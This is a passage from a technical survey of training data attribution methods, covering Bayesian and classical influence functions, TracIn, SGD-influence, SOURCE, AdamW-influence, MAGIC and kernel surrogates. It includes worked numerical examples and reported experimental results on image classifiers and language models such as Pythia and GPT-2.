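Kreer and colleagues tested the BIF by retraining on 100 random subsets of the data and correlating the resulting query losses with predictions from the influence scores. On a small image classifier, the BIF did about as well as EK-FAC. When they fine-tuned the 14-million-parameter Pythia model on Wikipedia text, the BIF scored 0.110, against 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the plain gradient product. The standard deviations were all above 0.1, and the BIF's score was the best from a wide search over sampler settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to difficulties with sampling in language models. The evidence for this method's influence curves is therefore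 weaker for language models than for small networks.

### Influence when a model moves between two phases

Lee and colleagues use the BIF to argue that influence should change abruptly at certain points in training. The argument comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models whose Hessian has no inverse. In this theory, regions of weight space compete for probability. The region with the lowest value of roughly

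n × (average loss) + c × ln n

wins, where n is the number of training examples and c measures the complexity of the solutions in the region. Suppose a simple solution has an average loss of 0.50 and c = 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and c = 20. The two are level at about n = 9,100. At n = 8,000 the simple solution is about 19,000 times as probable as the complex one, and by n = 10,000 the complex one is about 2,700 times as probable. The theory calls such regions phases and the switch a phase transition.

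Around the switch, the distribution has substantial probability in both phases, U and V. The law of total covariance then splits the covariance of two losses into two parts:

Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = [π_U Cov_U + π_V Cov_V] + π_U π_V (μᵢ,U − μᵢ,V)(μⱼ,U − μⱼ,V)

Here π_U and π_V are the probabilities of the phases, and μᵢ,U is the average loss on example i within phase U. The bracketed term is the average covariance within the phases. The remaining term comes from the difference in average losses between the phases. If moving from U to V lowers the loss on both examples, that adds positive covariance even if the two examples interfere with each other within each phase.

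Suppose the covariance within each phase is −0.1, and the average losses on the two examples differ between phases by 1.0 and 0.8.

| Probability of phase U | Within phases | Between phases | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | −0.1 | 0.008 | −0.092 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.072 | −0.028 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.072 | −0.028 |
| 0.01 | −0.1 | 0.008 | −0.092 |

The example harms the query before and after the transition but seems to help it while the probability of U is between about 0.15 and 0.85. The peak is highest for the examples on which the two phases differ most, so it could identify the data that a transition concerns. If one phase does better on the first example and worse on the second, the between-phase term is negative and produces a dip instead. A sign change can also be permanent if the covariance within U differs from the covariance within V.

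A real network has one set of weights at each step, not an equal mixture of two phases. A sampler confined to the neighbourhood of a checkpoint can detect the between-phase term only if it can reach both phases. The argument is therefore a reason to look for peaks and reversals, but experiments are needed to show whether they occur.

### A network that learns animals and plants

The first test used a toy model that Saxe and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its dataset has eight objects, such as dog, cat, sparrow and pine, each with 15 features. The features form a hierarchy that separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. The network has two linear layers, so its output is a product of two weight matrices, much like the a·b model. Training starts from very small weights, and the network learns the broad distinctions before the fine ones.

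This order follows from an exact formula. If a distinction has strength s in the data, its strength in the network grows as

g(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/g₀)

where g₀ is its small starting value and τ depends on the learning rate. With g₀ = 0.001, a distinction of strength 2 is half learned at t = 1.9τ and one of strength 1 at t = 3.5τ. Each stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

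Lee and colleagues measured the BIF at checkpoints throughout this run. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, dog helped sparrow and harmed pine. Later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds, dog harmed sparrow. This harm peaked at about the time the network's internal representations of mammals and birds split apart. The influence between dog and cat reversed in a similar way later, as the network came to distinguish them.

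As a check, they removed dog from the data, trained again, and compared the losses on the other objects at each point in training. These leave-one-out curves resembled the BIF curves, as did an influence formula they derived from the exact solution. The displayed match with the BIF slightly overstates the agreement, because they showed the sampler settings that agreed best with leave-one-out retraining. But that choice cannot explain the reversals, which also appear in the retraining. Damped classical influence functions showed a similar trend.

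Lee and colleagues also removed dog for only 100 epochs at a time (an epoch is one pass through the data), with starting points 200 epochs apart. For cat, losing dog was most harmful at around epoch 3,000 and most beneficial at around epoch 6,000, matching the extremes of the influence curve. The critical period for sparrow came earlier, as the hierarchy would suggest. They added up the loss difference only during each removal, so the experiment shows when dog matters to cat's current learning, but not whether a brief removal has any lasting effect.

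### Induction patterns and brackets in Pythia

For language models, Lee and colleagues sorted tokens into six classes by their role in a text: parts of words, ends of words, formatting, opening delimiters such as "(", closing delimiters, and induction patterns. A token belongs to an induction pattern if it follows the same token as it did earlier in the text, like the second "Lovelace" in a text that repeats "Ada Lovelace". They computed the correlation between the losses of pairs of tokens at checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model and averaged it over each pair of classes, leaving out pairs of identical tokens.

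Influence between induction tokens began to change noticeably at around step 128, strengthened until about step 30,000, and then declined. Tigges and colleagues studied the internal circuits of Pythia models in 2024 and likewise found that the induction circuit starts to form and later peaks at about these steps. The public checkpoints near step 128 are at steps 64 and 256, so the onset is known only to within that range.

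Opening and closing delimiters helped each other very early in training, but on average this soon reversed, as the model learned to tell them apart. When Lee and colleagues looked at each type of bracket separately, they found that opening and closing brackets of the same type could come to help each other later in training. This happened for square, curly and angle brackets but not for parentheses.

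Pythia's checkpoints are sparse in the period when induction develops fastest, so Lee and colleagues trained their own copy of the model and saved it every 100 steps up to step 20,000. They tested it on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeats the first. No two sequences shared any tokens, so a correlation between the repeated halves of different sequences could not come from shared vocabulary. That correlation rose suddenly, peaked and levelled off, while correlations involving the unrepeated halves stayed low.

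They also measured induction heads, the parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The induction score, which measures how strongly a part does this, began to rise just before the correlation did. The influence curve therefore showed the change as it happened but did not predict it.

### Giving induction data more weight at different times

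If influence depends on the stage of training, the same extra data should have different effects at different times. Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps. In each run, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during one 500-step window, which began at step 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000. (The paper reports five runs but lists these six windows.) All runs had the same initial weights and data order.

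Without intervention, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed them or prevented stable heads from forming. Extra weight in the window at step 2,000 had little effect on when they formed, and in later windows it sped up learning. The induction score rose sharply during the windows at steps 4,000 and 5,000.

The unmodified run fits this pattern, with influence between induction tokens rising slowly in the first 2,000 steps and much faster afterwards. The early windows are the more informative result, because extra emphasis on a skill the model is about to learn could be expected to speed up learning, but harm from the same emphasis a few thousand steps earlier is harder to anticipate. However, the windows that helped were also the later ones, so a rule based on the step number or on the first signs of induction heads might have predicted the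 outcome equally well. The experiment did not compare influence with such rules.

### The gap between Bayesian theory and gradient descent

Lee and colleagues say the main theoretical gap in their work is the link between Bayesian learning and real training. In the Bayesian account, the distribution depends on which examples are in the data but not on their order, and probability can move between regions no matter how far apart they are. Gradient descent moves one set of weights along a continuous path that depends on the starting point, the order of the data and the optimiser. The weights can linger at a point such as a = b = 0 in the two-weight model, where the slope is zero even though better weights exist.

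The Bayesian phase transition happens because n, the number of training examples, grows, but the toy network trains on the same eight objects throughout. Its stages follow from the exact formula for gradient descent starting from small weights. The experiment is therefore good evidence that influence changes in stages, but much weaker evidence that Bayesian phase transitions cause the stages.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, since initial weights and batches vary between runs, and study how removing an example changes that distribution. They prove, without assuming a single minimum, that classical influence functions approximate this change when training is long enough. The result supports the idea of influence on a distribution of models, but it gives little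 support to scores taken in the middle of a run because it concerns the limit of long training.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing an example's weight has the predicted effect. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then deleted the top or bottom 2.5%, or doubled their weight, and followed four language models through fine-tuning. The effects were inconsistent and sometimes went in the opposite direction to the prediction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked much better. They also computed the BIF at successive checkpoints, and the rewritten responses that declined to answer scored higher than the originals at every checkpoint.

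This does not directly contradict the induction experiment, where a fourfold weight had large effects. Lee and colleagues chose their tokens by a fixed pattern and used influence only to interpret the timing, whereas Luo and colleagues used influence scores to select individual examples, which is a harder test.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence scores identify the right kind of data. They trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a certain grammatical construction or fact, to confirm that the model had learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether three approximate influence methods ranked the same sentences highly. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact itself. They computed all the scores from the final weights, so the test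 does not cover earlier checkpoints.

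## Influence of training data added up over the whole run

A score computed at one checkpoint leaves out the rest of training, but some methods cover the whole trajectory. Of these, TracIn adds up the changes in the query's loss at the steps that used a training example. Most of the others estimate how the finished model would differ if those steps had left the example out. The two approaches can give very different scores, even in a run of two steps.

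### TracIn

TracIn adds one gradient product for every step that used example z:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(z, θₜ) · ∇ℓ(q, θₜ)

If a step averages over a batch of b examples, each example's term shrinks by a factor of b. Pruthi and colleagues checked the slope approximation on a digit classifier with 240,000 weights. At individual steps, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in a query's loss was 0.978. (As the steps become very small, a related sum gives an exact formula for the model's output, with a path kernel in place of the plain gradient product.)

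The full sum needs the weights at every step, so the practical version uses a few checkpoints. It assumes that training visits each example once between neighbouring checkpoints, and it computes the gradients at the first checkpoint after the visit. Using checkpoints can change the score a lot. In the two-step run, the term for target 4 is 0.5 × 12 = 6 with the weights from that step, but 0.5 × 3.75 = 1.875 if the only checkpoint is the final one. Pruthi and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because late in training the gradients are tiny and add little.

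The main test of TracIn was finding wrong labels. The test changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, then ranked all the images by self-influence, which is the influence of an example on its own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two earlier methods. This is weaker evidence for TracIn than it looks, because the product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, so the test mainly shows that mislabelled examples have large gradients. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) ran a similar test at a single set of weights and got the same detection score from gradient length alone. Neither test shows whether the method can find the examples that matter for a different query.

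### Following a deletion to the end of the run

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) introduced SGD-influence, the origin of most current methods of this kind. SGD-influence compares the actual run with a second run that has the same initial weights and the same batches, except that the training example z is removed.

Suppose the actual run used z only at step s. Without z, the weights after that step differ by η∇ℓ(z, θₛ). The next step then starts from a slightly different place, where the gradient differs by roughly the curvature times the displacement. Each later step therefore multiplies the displacement by I − ηₜHₜ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch and I is the identity matrix. The estimated influence is the final displacement times the query's slope at the end of training:

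SGD-influence(z, q) = ηₛ ∇ℓ(q, θ_T) · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇ℓ(z, θₛ)

Where the curvature is positive and the learning rate is small enough, each factor shrinks the displacement, so later training partly makes up for the missing example.

In the two-step run, deleting the step on target 4 leaves a final weight of 0.5 instead of 1.5.

| Method | Calculation | Influence of target 4 |
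| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining without the step | 3.125 − 1.125 | 2.0 |
| SGD-influence | 0.5 × (−1.5) × 0.5 × (−4) | 1.5 |
| TracIn, single term | 0.5 × (−3) × (−4) | 6 |

SGD-influence gives the exact change in the final weight here. The deletion shifts the weight by −2, and the step on target 1 halves this shift to −1. The missing 0.5 comes from using a straight line to convert the shift into a change in loss. The query's slope at the final weight is −1.5, so the line gives a rise of 1.5, but the loss curves upwards and rises by 2.0.

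TracIn's figure is four times as large as SGD-influence's because it uses the slope of the query's loss before the step, which is twice as steep as at the end, and leaves out the next step's halving of the effect. Half of its gap from 2.0 comes from using that slope to estimate the drop in loss at the step, which was actually 4. The other half arises because retraining also changes the effect of the step on target 1. TracIn doesn't count that change, so this half is not an error.

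To compute SGD-influence, Hara and colleagues save the weights, the learning rate and the list of examples at every step. They then work backwards from the query's final gradient, multiplying by one factor at a time. A single backward pass scores every training example for that query without building the Hessian, because multiplying the Hessian by a vector needs only a gradient-like calculation. Storage is the main obstacle. With a billion weights at two bytes each, one step takes 2 gigabytes and a run of 143,000 steps takes 286 terabytes.

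Hara and colleagues tested the method on datasets of 200 examples by deleting each example in turn and comparing the estimated effects with the true ones, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. The correlation was 0.93 to 0.95 for logistic regression, which has a single minimum. For a small neural network, it was 0.75 on census data, 0.45 on newsgroup posts and 0.45 on handwritten digits, while classical influence functions scored 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 on the same three datasets. Their theory also suggests that the estimates may be less accurate for long runs, because the bound on the error for neural networks grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. For cleaning data, retracing only the last epoch worked about as well as retracing them all, but that shortcut cannot measure influence from earlier epochs.

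### Replacing thousands of steps with a few segments

Working back through every update is called unrolling. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) present SOURCE, which replaces the individual steps with a few segments, such as pretraining and fine-tuning. They assume that the average gradient and curvature stay constant within a segment, and that random variations in both are independent from step to step.

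Under these assumptions, a segment of K steps with learning rate η multiplies an existing displacement by e^(−ηKσ) in a direction with curvature σ. Leaving an example out during the segment adds a new displacement, proportional to the example's average gradient times

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

The table gives both factors for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Curvature σ | Share of an earlier displacement that survives | Factor for a new displacement | Damped inverse, 1/(σ + 0.1) |
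| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 9.5 | 9.1 |

Training erases almost all of an earlier displacement in the steep direction and leaves most of it in the flat one. The last column is the damped influence function with λ = 1/(ηK), which is close to the factor beside it. Damping can therefore also be understood as a way to approximate the limited length of training, and this formula sets λ, which people otherwise tune by hand. With this λ, an influence function is roughly SOURCE with a single segment.

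SOURCE needs only a few checkpoints. The experiments used six, so it took about six times as much compute as an influence function with the same EK-FAC approximation. For data from an early stage, it multiplies the displacement by the share that survives each later segment, so it can attribute a fine-tuned model's output to pretraining data. Bae and colleagues report that it predicted the effects of retraining better than earlier methods on models of up to 120 million weights, especially when training had several stages or stopped early.

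SOURCE loses resolution in time because it averages over possible batch orders, so it gives an example the same score whether the run used it at the start or the end of a segment. Its assumption of constant gradients and curvature is also least plausible when a model is changing quickly, which is often the period of most interest. More segments would help but would require more computation.

### One stored vector per training example

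SGD-influence needs a new backward pass for each query. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with data value embeddings. Each embedding estimates how the final weights would change if one training step left out one example. The embeddings don't depend on the query, so one set works for every query. The influence score is the dot product of the embedding and the query's gradient at the final weights.

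The algorithm starts at the last step with a matrix W of zeros. For each example z in the batch, with gradient g, it computes

e = η (I − W) g

and then adds the batch average of e gᵀ to W before moving one step back. W keeps track of how much later training would shrink a displacement. This replaces the true curvature with the average of g gᵀ, which requires only gradients.

In the two-step run, the embedding of target 1 is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and W becomes 0.5. The embedding of target 4 is then 0.5 × 0.5 × (−4) = −1, the correct displacement. This is partly luck, because the gradient on target 1 is 1 and its square equals the true curvature. If that target had been 0, the gradient would have been 2 and its square 4, so the factor for the step would have been 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1 instead of 0.5. The score would then have had the wrong sign. Smaller learning rates make this less likely.

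W has one row and one column for every weight in the model, so large models require compression. The usual method is random projection, which replaces each gradient with a much shorter list of random combinations of its entries and roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.

### Where the errors come from

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how well such scores match retraining. They deleted single examples from single steps, finished each run with everything else unchanged, and compared the query losses with the estimates. They divide the error into three parts:

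- Configuration error arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the real one, for instance another optimiser or learning rate schedule.
- Algorithm error comes from approximations, mainly the use of straight-line estimates.
- System error comes from rounding and from hardware that does not give identical results each time. It also affects retraining, and it was small.

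The largest configuration error came from using SGD formulas for models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam. Apart from a correction that matters mainly in early steps, AdamW's update is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η m / (√v + ε)

Here g is the batch gradient, m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square, λ sets the rate of weight decay, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With the correction, m = g and v = g² at the first step, so every weight moves by about η whatever the size of its gradient. If two examples each supply half of the gradient, leaving one out barely changes this step, but the SGD formula predicts a step half as large. Leaving it out also changes later steps through m and v.

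Deng and colleagues therefore developed AdamW-influence, which tracks the displacement of m and v as well as that of the weights. It takes about three times as much memory and computation as the SGD version. Random projection would mix up the separate scaling of each weight, so AdamW-influence uses a random subset of the weights instead. For the language models, the researchers averaged the scores from ten subsets.

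The table gives Spearman correlations with retraining for models trained with AdamW. The first two models are small digit classifiers, one fully connected and one convolutional. GPT-2 was trained further on WikiText, and Llama 3.2-1B was fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction data.

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
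| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The correct formula did better in every row. When Deng and colleagues trained the digit classifiers with SGD instead, the SGD formula did better by similar margins, for instance 0.707 against 0.047 for the fully connected network at 10⁻³. The gain therefore comes from matching the formula to the optimiser, not from one formula being better in general.

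With the optimiser corrected, most of the remaining error came from estimating the displacement of the weights. A higher learning rate makes the linear estimate less accurate at each step, and the errors build up over more steps when more of the run remains. AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates when the batch was used very near the end of training.

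The GPT-2 results show how quickly long runs become a problem. With text blocks of 256 tokens, doubling the data raised the number of steps from 48 to 96. The correlation then fell from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 10⁻⁵. All the runs in the table were under 100 steps, so even the good correlations are weak evidence about a pretraining run of 100,000 steps.

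Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error that needs no retraining. If d is the estimated displacement of the weights at step t, the new error in weight i at that step grows roughly as

ηₜ ( ‖d‖² / √vᵢ + (Hₜd)ᵢ² / vᵢ )

and adding this up over the remaining steps gives the total. On the two digit classifiers, at two learning rates each, its rank correlation with the true error in the weights was 0.83 to 0.89 across 4,992 training examples. This could help a user decide which scores to distrust. However, the formula depends on the size of the displacement, so part of the correlation may simply reflect that examples with large effects also have large errors. An error in the weights also matters only as far as it affects the query.

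### Looking a few steps ahead

If errors build up over time, it may be better to track an example's effect for only part of the run. Deng and colleagues use this idea to select training data. At each step they draw a batch of candidates, estimate how much training on each one now would lower the loss on validation examples K steps later, and train on the best ones. Setting K = 0 counts only the immediate effect, as in a single term of TracIn, while the largest possible K covers the whole remaining run.

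A larger K captures more of the example's later effect but also adds more error, so the best K should be larger when the learning rate is low. On the fully connected digit classifier, the best of four values was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. Since 25 was the largest value tested, the best K at 10⁻⁴ could be higher.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on half of the candidates from the instruction dataset Tulu3 and measured perplexity on a separate question-answering set. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Selecting data during training with K = 2 gave a perplexity of 1.886. Scoring the data over a complete run and then retraining on the best half gave 1.957 with AdamW-influence and 2.152 with TracIn. Selecting during training has two advantages, smaller errors and scores that always refer to the current weights, and the experiment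 does not separate their effects.

### Exact derivatives with MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, differentiate through the real training procedure without approximating the curvature. They give each training example a weight w, where 1 means the example is used normally and 0 means it is left out. The final loss on the query is then a function of these weights, and MAGIC computes its exact gradient at the point where every weight is 1.

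In the two-step run, giving target 4 importance w moves the weight to 2w after the first step and to w + 0.5 after the second. The query's loss is

½ (w − 2.5)²

with a slope of −1.5 at w = 1. MAGIC therefore predicts that deleting target 4 will raise the loss by 1.5, the same as SGD-influence. The derivative is exact, but a straight line from w = 1 to w = 0 still misses the true rise of 2.0. With plain SGD and exact Hessians, the two methods compute the same quantity. MAGIC also covers Adam, and it doesn't have to store every step. Its algorithm, REPLAY, keeps a small number of saved states, which grows with the logarithm of the run length, and recomputes the others as it works backwards.

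Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1% of the training data and retraining with the same initial weights and data order. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions. The best earlier method reached 0.25 on images, and none beat chance on Gemma-2B. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the earlier methods because they aim to predict the average over many possible runs. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of removed data rose towards 20%, as expected from a straight-line estimate.

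Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For the image classifier, a small model, one query takes about 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, but fifty queries would take as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs. To reduce this computation, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) treats the derivatives for many queries as the rows of one matrix and tries to recover them together. For choosing data, a validation measure can serve as the only query, as in *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to select demonstrations for imitation learning.

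MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, so that a small change in the importance of the data changes the slope only slightly. Many standard training setups don't satisfy this. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and using the result as the starting point. MAGIC then cannot attribute anything to the data from those steps, which is a serious limitation for anyone studying how early training shapes a model.

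Long runs also cause a numerical problem. If the displacement grows by just 1% per step in some direction, after 10,000 steps it is about 10⁴³ times larger, a factor too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports such overflows when unrolling thousands of pretraining steps. It also says that stabilised scores still need checking against retraining, and sets up such a check with two language models of 86 and 152 million weights that learn arithmetic from scratch.

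All of these deletion estimates leave the later data unchanged. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that this fails when the model's behaviour affects what data it receives next. Deleting an early example would then also change later examples, and replaying the recorded batches would miss that part of the effect.

### Recording gradients during training

Attribution tools usually make an extra pass over the training data after training to compute a gradient for every example. Training already computes nearly everything this pass requires, and Traceprop saves it instead of discarding it. For a linear layer, the gradient for one example is a sum over tokens of the layer's input multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Traceprop captures both during training, compresses them with small random projections and stores the result. It also accumulates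 the statistics for an approximate curvature correction similar to EK-FAC.

Nautival measured the overhead during LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. On Pythia-1B, Traceprop added 2.6% to the training time, compared with 10.7% for the fastest setup of LogIX, an existing tool. On Pythia-6.9B, Traceprop added 11.3% and the same LogIX setup added 27.0%. LogIX's default setup, which needs a separate pass for the curvature statistics, added 148% on Pythia-1B.

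In a test on a small transformer, the scores matched the effects of retraining about as well as LogIX's did, with rank correlations of 0.641 and 0.639. These scores used gradients from the finished model, so the test covered the compression and the curvature correction but not adding up gradients from the whole run. A separate test on one GPT-2 fine-tuning run used plain dot products to compare gradients recorded during training with gradients from the final checkpoint. The correlations were very low, at 0.087 and 0.031, and the difference was within about one standard deviation.

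The recorded gradients also don't provide everything TracIn or SGD-influence needs. A query that arrives after training has a gradient only at the final weights, unless someone replays the run from checkpoints. For target 4 in the two-step run, combining the recorded gradient with the query's final one gives 0.5 × (−4) × (−1.5) = 3, before any curvature correction. This is between TracIn's 6 and SGD-influence's 1.5 because it uses the query's final slope but ignores the effect of the later step.

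### When early help and late harm cancel

Adding up influence over the whole run hides sign changes between stages of learning. Timing can matter even when the sign stays the same. When Pruthi and colleagues looked for wrong labels in CIFAR-10 at single checkpoints, they picked out more deer and frogs at the 30th and more trucks at the 150th, probably because the network learned these classes at different times.

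A slightly longer run of the one-weight model shows the uses and limits of a total. Suppose the model trains on target 1, then target 4, then target 1 again. The weight goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 2.25, and finally to 1.625. The table gives the influence of target 1 on the same query as before, target 3.

| Measure | First use | Second use | Both uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual fall in the query's loss at the step | 1.375 | −0.664 | 0.711 |
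| SGD-influence | 0.172 | −0.859 | −0.688 |
| Retraining without that use | 0.180 | −0.664 | −0.445 |

The first row shows what TracIn estimates. Its total is positive, even though deleting target 1 would improve the final model. The first step on target 1 moved the weight closer to the query, but without that step, the step on target 4 would have covered most of the same distance. The harm from the late step on target 1 remained because no later step corrected it. The total of the changes during a run can therefore have the opposite sign to the effect of deletion, so cancellation is only part of the problem.

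Still, 0.711 correctly measures a contribution to the fall in the query's loss during this run. Together with the 2.844 from target 4, it accounts for the whole fall from 4.5 to 0.945. A developer who wants to know which data lowered the loss therefore needs the first row. Deciding whether to remove an example requires the last row, where help and harm cancel, as they should, because only the net effect reaches the finished model.

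Pruthi and colleagues point out that deletion can miss the influence of duplicated examples, because removing one copy may change almost nothing even if the copies together had a large effect. TracIn assigns influence to every copy.

The simplest way to study how a behaviour developed is to plot the separate terms by step, since most of these methods already compute them before adding them up. The first row then shows when the query's loss changed, and the second shows how much of each change lasted to the end of training.

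## Surrogates that write a prediction as a sum over training examples

A kernel machine makes a prediction by comparing the query with each training example:

y(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

K is the kernel, which scores how similar two examples are. Fitting the model determines the weight aᵢ of each example and the constant b. If two training examples have weights of 3 and −1 and their similarities to the query are 0.9 and 0.2, they contribute 2.7 and −0.2, and the prediction is 2.5 plus b. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one training example, so the terms themselves are the attribution.

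A neural network's prediction has no separate term for each training example, because training blends all the examples into the same weights. But one can fit a kernel machine to imitate the network and read the kernel machine's terms instead. These terms explain the output itself, rather than the loss as TracIn and most deletion estimates do, so the query doesn't need a known correct answer.

### Replacing the last layer

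The last layer of a classifier is usually linear. Each class's logit is w · h(x), where h(x) is the list of numbers from the layer below and w holds the weights for that class. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Yeh and colleagues, turns this layer into a kernel machine. Suppose training minimises the average loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖², and w has reached a point where the slope of this total is zero. Rearranging that condition gives

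w = Σᵢ aᵢ h(xᵢ), with aᵢ = −ℓ′ᵢ / (2λn)

where ℓ′ᵢ is the slope of example i's loss with respect to the logit and n is the number of training examples. The logit for a query is then a sum of terms aᵢ h(xᵢ) · h(x). An example contributes a lot if the model fits it badly and its h resembles the query's.

In the one-weight model with targets 4 and 1, h is always 1. With λ = 0.125, the penalised loss is smallest at θ = 2, and the two examples contribute 4 and −2 to the prediction. With λ = 0.0125, it is smallest at θ = 2.44, and they contribute 31.2 and −28.8. The prediction rises by only 0.44, but the contributions become about 8 and 14 times as large. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the split between examples is meaningful.

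The loss gradient is not zero at a checkpoint taken partway through training, so the method freezes the layers below the last one and trains the last layer to convergence with the penalty. The network's next update changes h for every training example, so the method must then recompute h and retrain the last layer. The scores describe the retrained layer, not the one in the checkpoint. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, describes the method as more numerically stable than influence functions but notes that it depends only on the final representation, while influence functions use the whole model.

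Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024), in *DualView*, a method since extended under the name DualXDA, also freeze the lower layers. They replace the last one with a support vector machine, a kernel machine that separates the classes by as wide a margin as possible. Their reason is theoretical work showing that gradient descent itself tends towards wide margins under certain conditions. The fit gives each training example i and class j a number λᵢⱼ of at least zero, and the contribution of example i to class c is

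- (sum of λᵢⱼ over the other classes) × h(xᵢ) · h(x), if example i belongs to class c
- −λᵢ꜀ × h(xᵢ) · h(x), if it belongs to another class.

Only examples in the margin between the classes get non-zero numbers, so each explanation includes relatively few examples. How many depends on a setting for how strictly the fit enforces the margin. As with representer points, each update to the network requires new representations and a new fit. The method can also break down a contribution to show which parts of the query image and the training image account for their similarity.

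Yolcu and colleagues evaluated the scores with four tests. Two check whether the highest-scoring training example has the same class or subclass as the query. The other two check whether the scores identify mislabeled examples and images with an artificial mark. A surrogate could pass all four and still produce outputs that differ from the network's.

### Kernels built from gradients

The tangent kernel compares two inputs by how they pull on the weights of the whole network:

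K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here f is an output of the network, and the gradients are taken at the checkpoint's weights. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sums this product over all classes and divides by the lengths of the gradients, so that every input has a similarity of 1 to itself. It then fits the example weights and constants on the training labels. The gradients stay fixed during the fit. Each change to the network requires recomputing all the gradients and repeating the fit.

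The surrogate is fitted to the labels without using the network's outputs, so any agreement with the network comes from the kernel. Engel and colleagues measured this agreement with Kendall's tau, comparing the probabilities that the network and the surrogate gave to the correct class of each test input. Equal accuracy would not show agreement, since two models can be right equally often and make different mistakes. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, tau ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. If there are no ties, this means the surrogate and the network ordered between 85% and 94% of pairs of inputs the same way.

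The table compares several kernels on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and BERT, a text model. The last row uses h(x) · h(x′), the same kernel as representer points and DualView, but with Engel and colleagues' own fitting procedure. The times are for one A100 processor.

| Kernel | Tau, ResNet-18 | Tau, BERT | Time, ResNet-18 | Time, BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tangent, normalised | 0.776 | 0.809 | 389 hours | 1,200 hours |
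| Same, with random projection | 0.737 | 0.800 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes |
| Tangent, not normalised | 0.658 | 0.5 | | |
| Last layer only | 0.630 | 0.52 | | |

All four surrogates came within 0.6 percentage points of the network's accuracy in both cases, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed most of these differences. The computation times matter even more when tracking a training run, since ten checkpoints of the ResNet-18 would take about 160 days with the full kernel and 11 hours with random projection, which loses little agreement.

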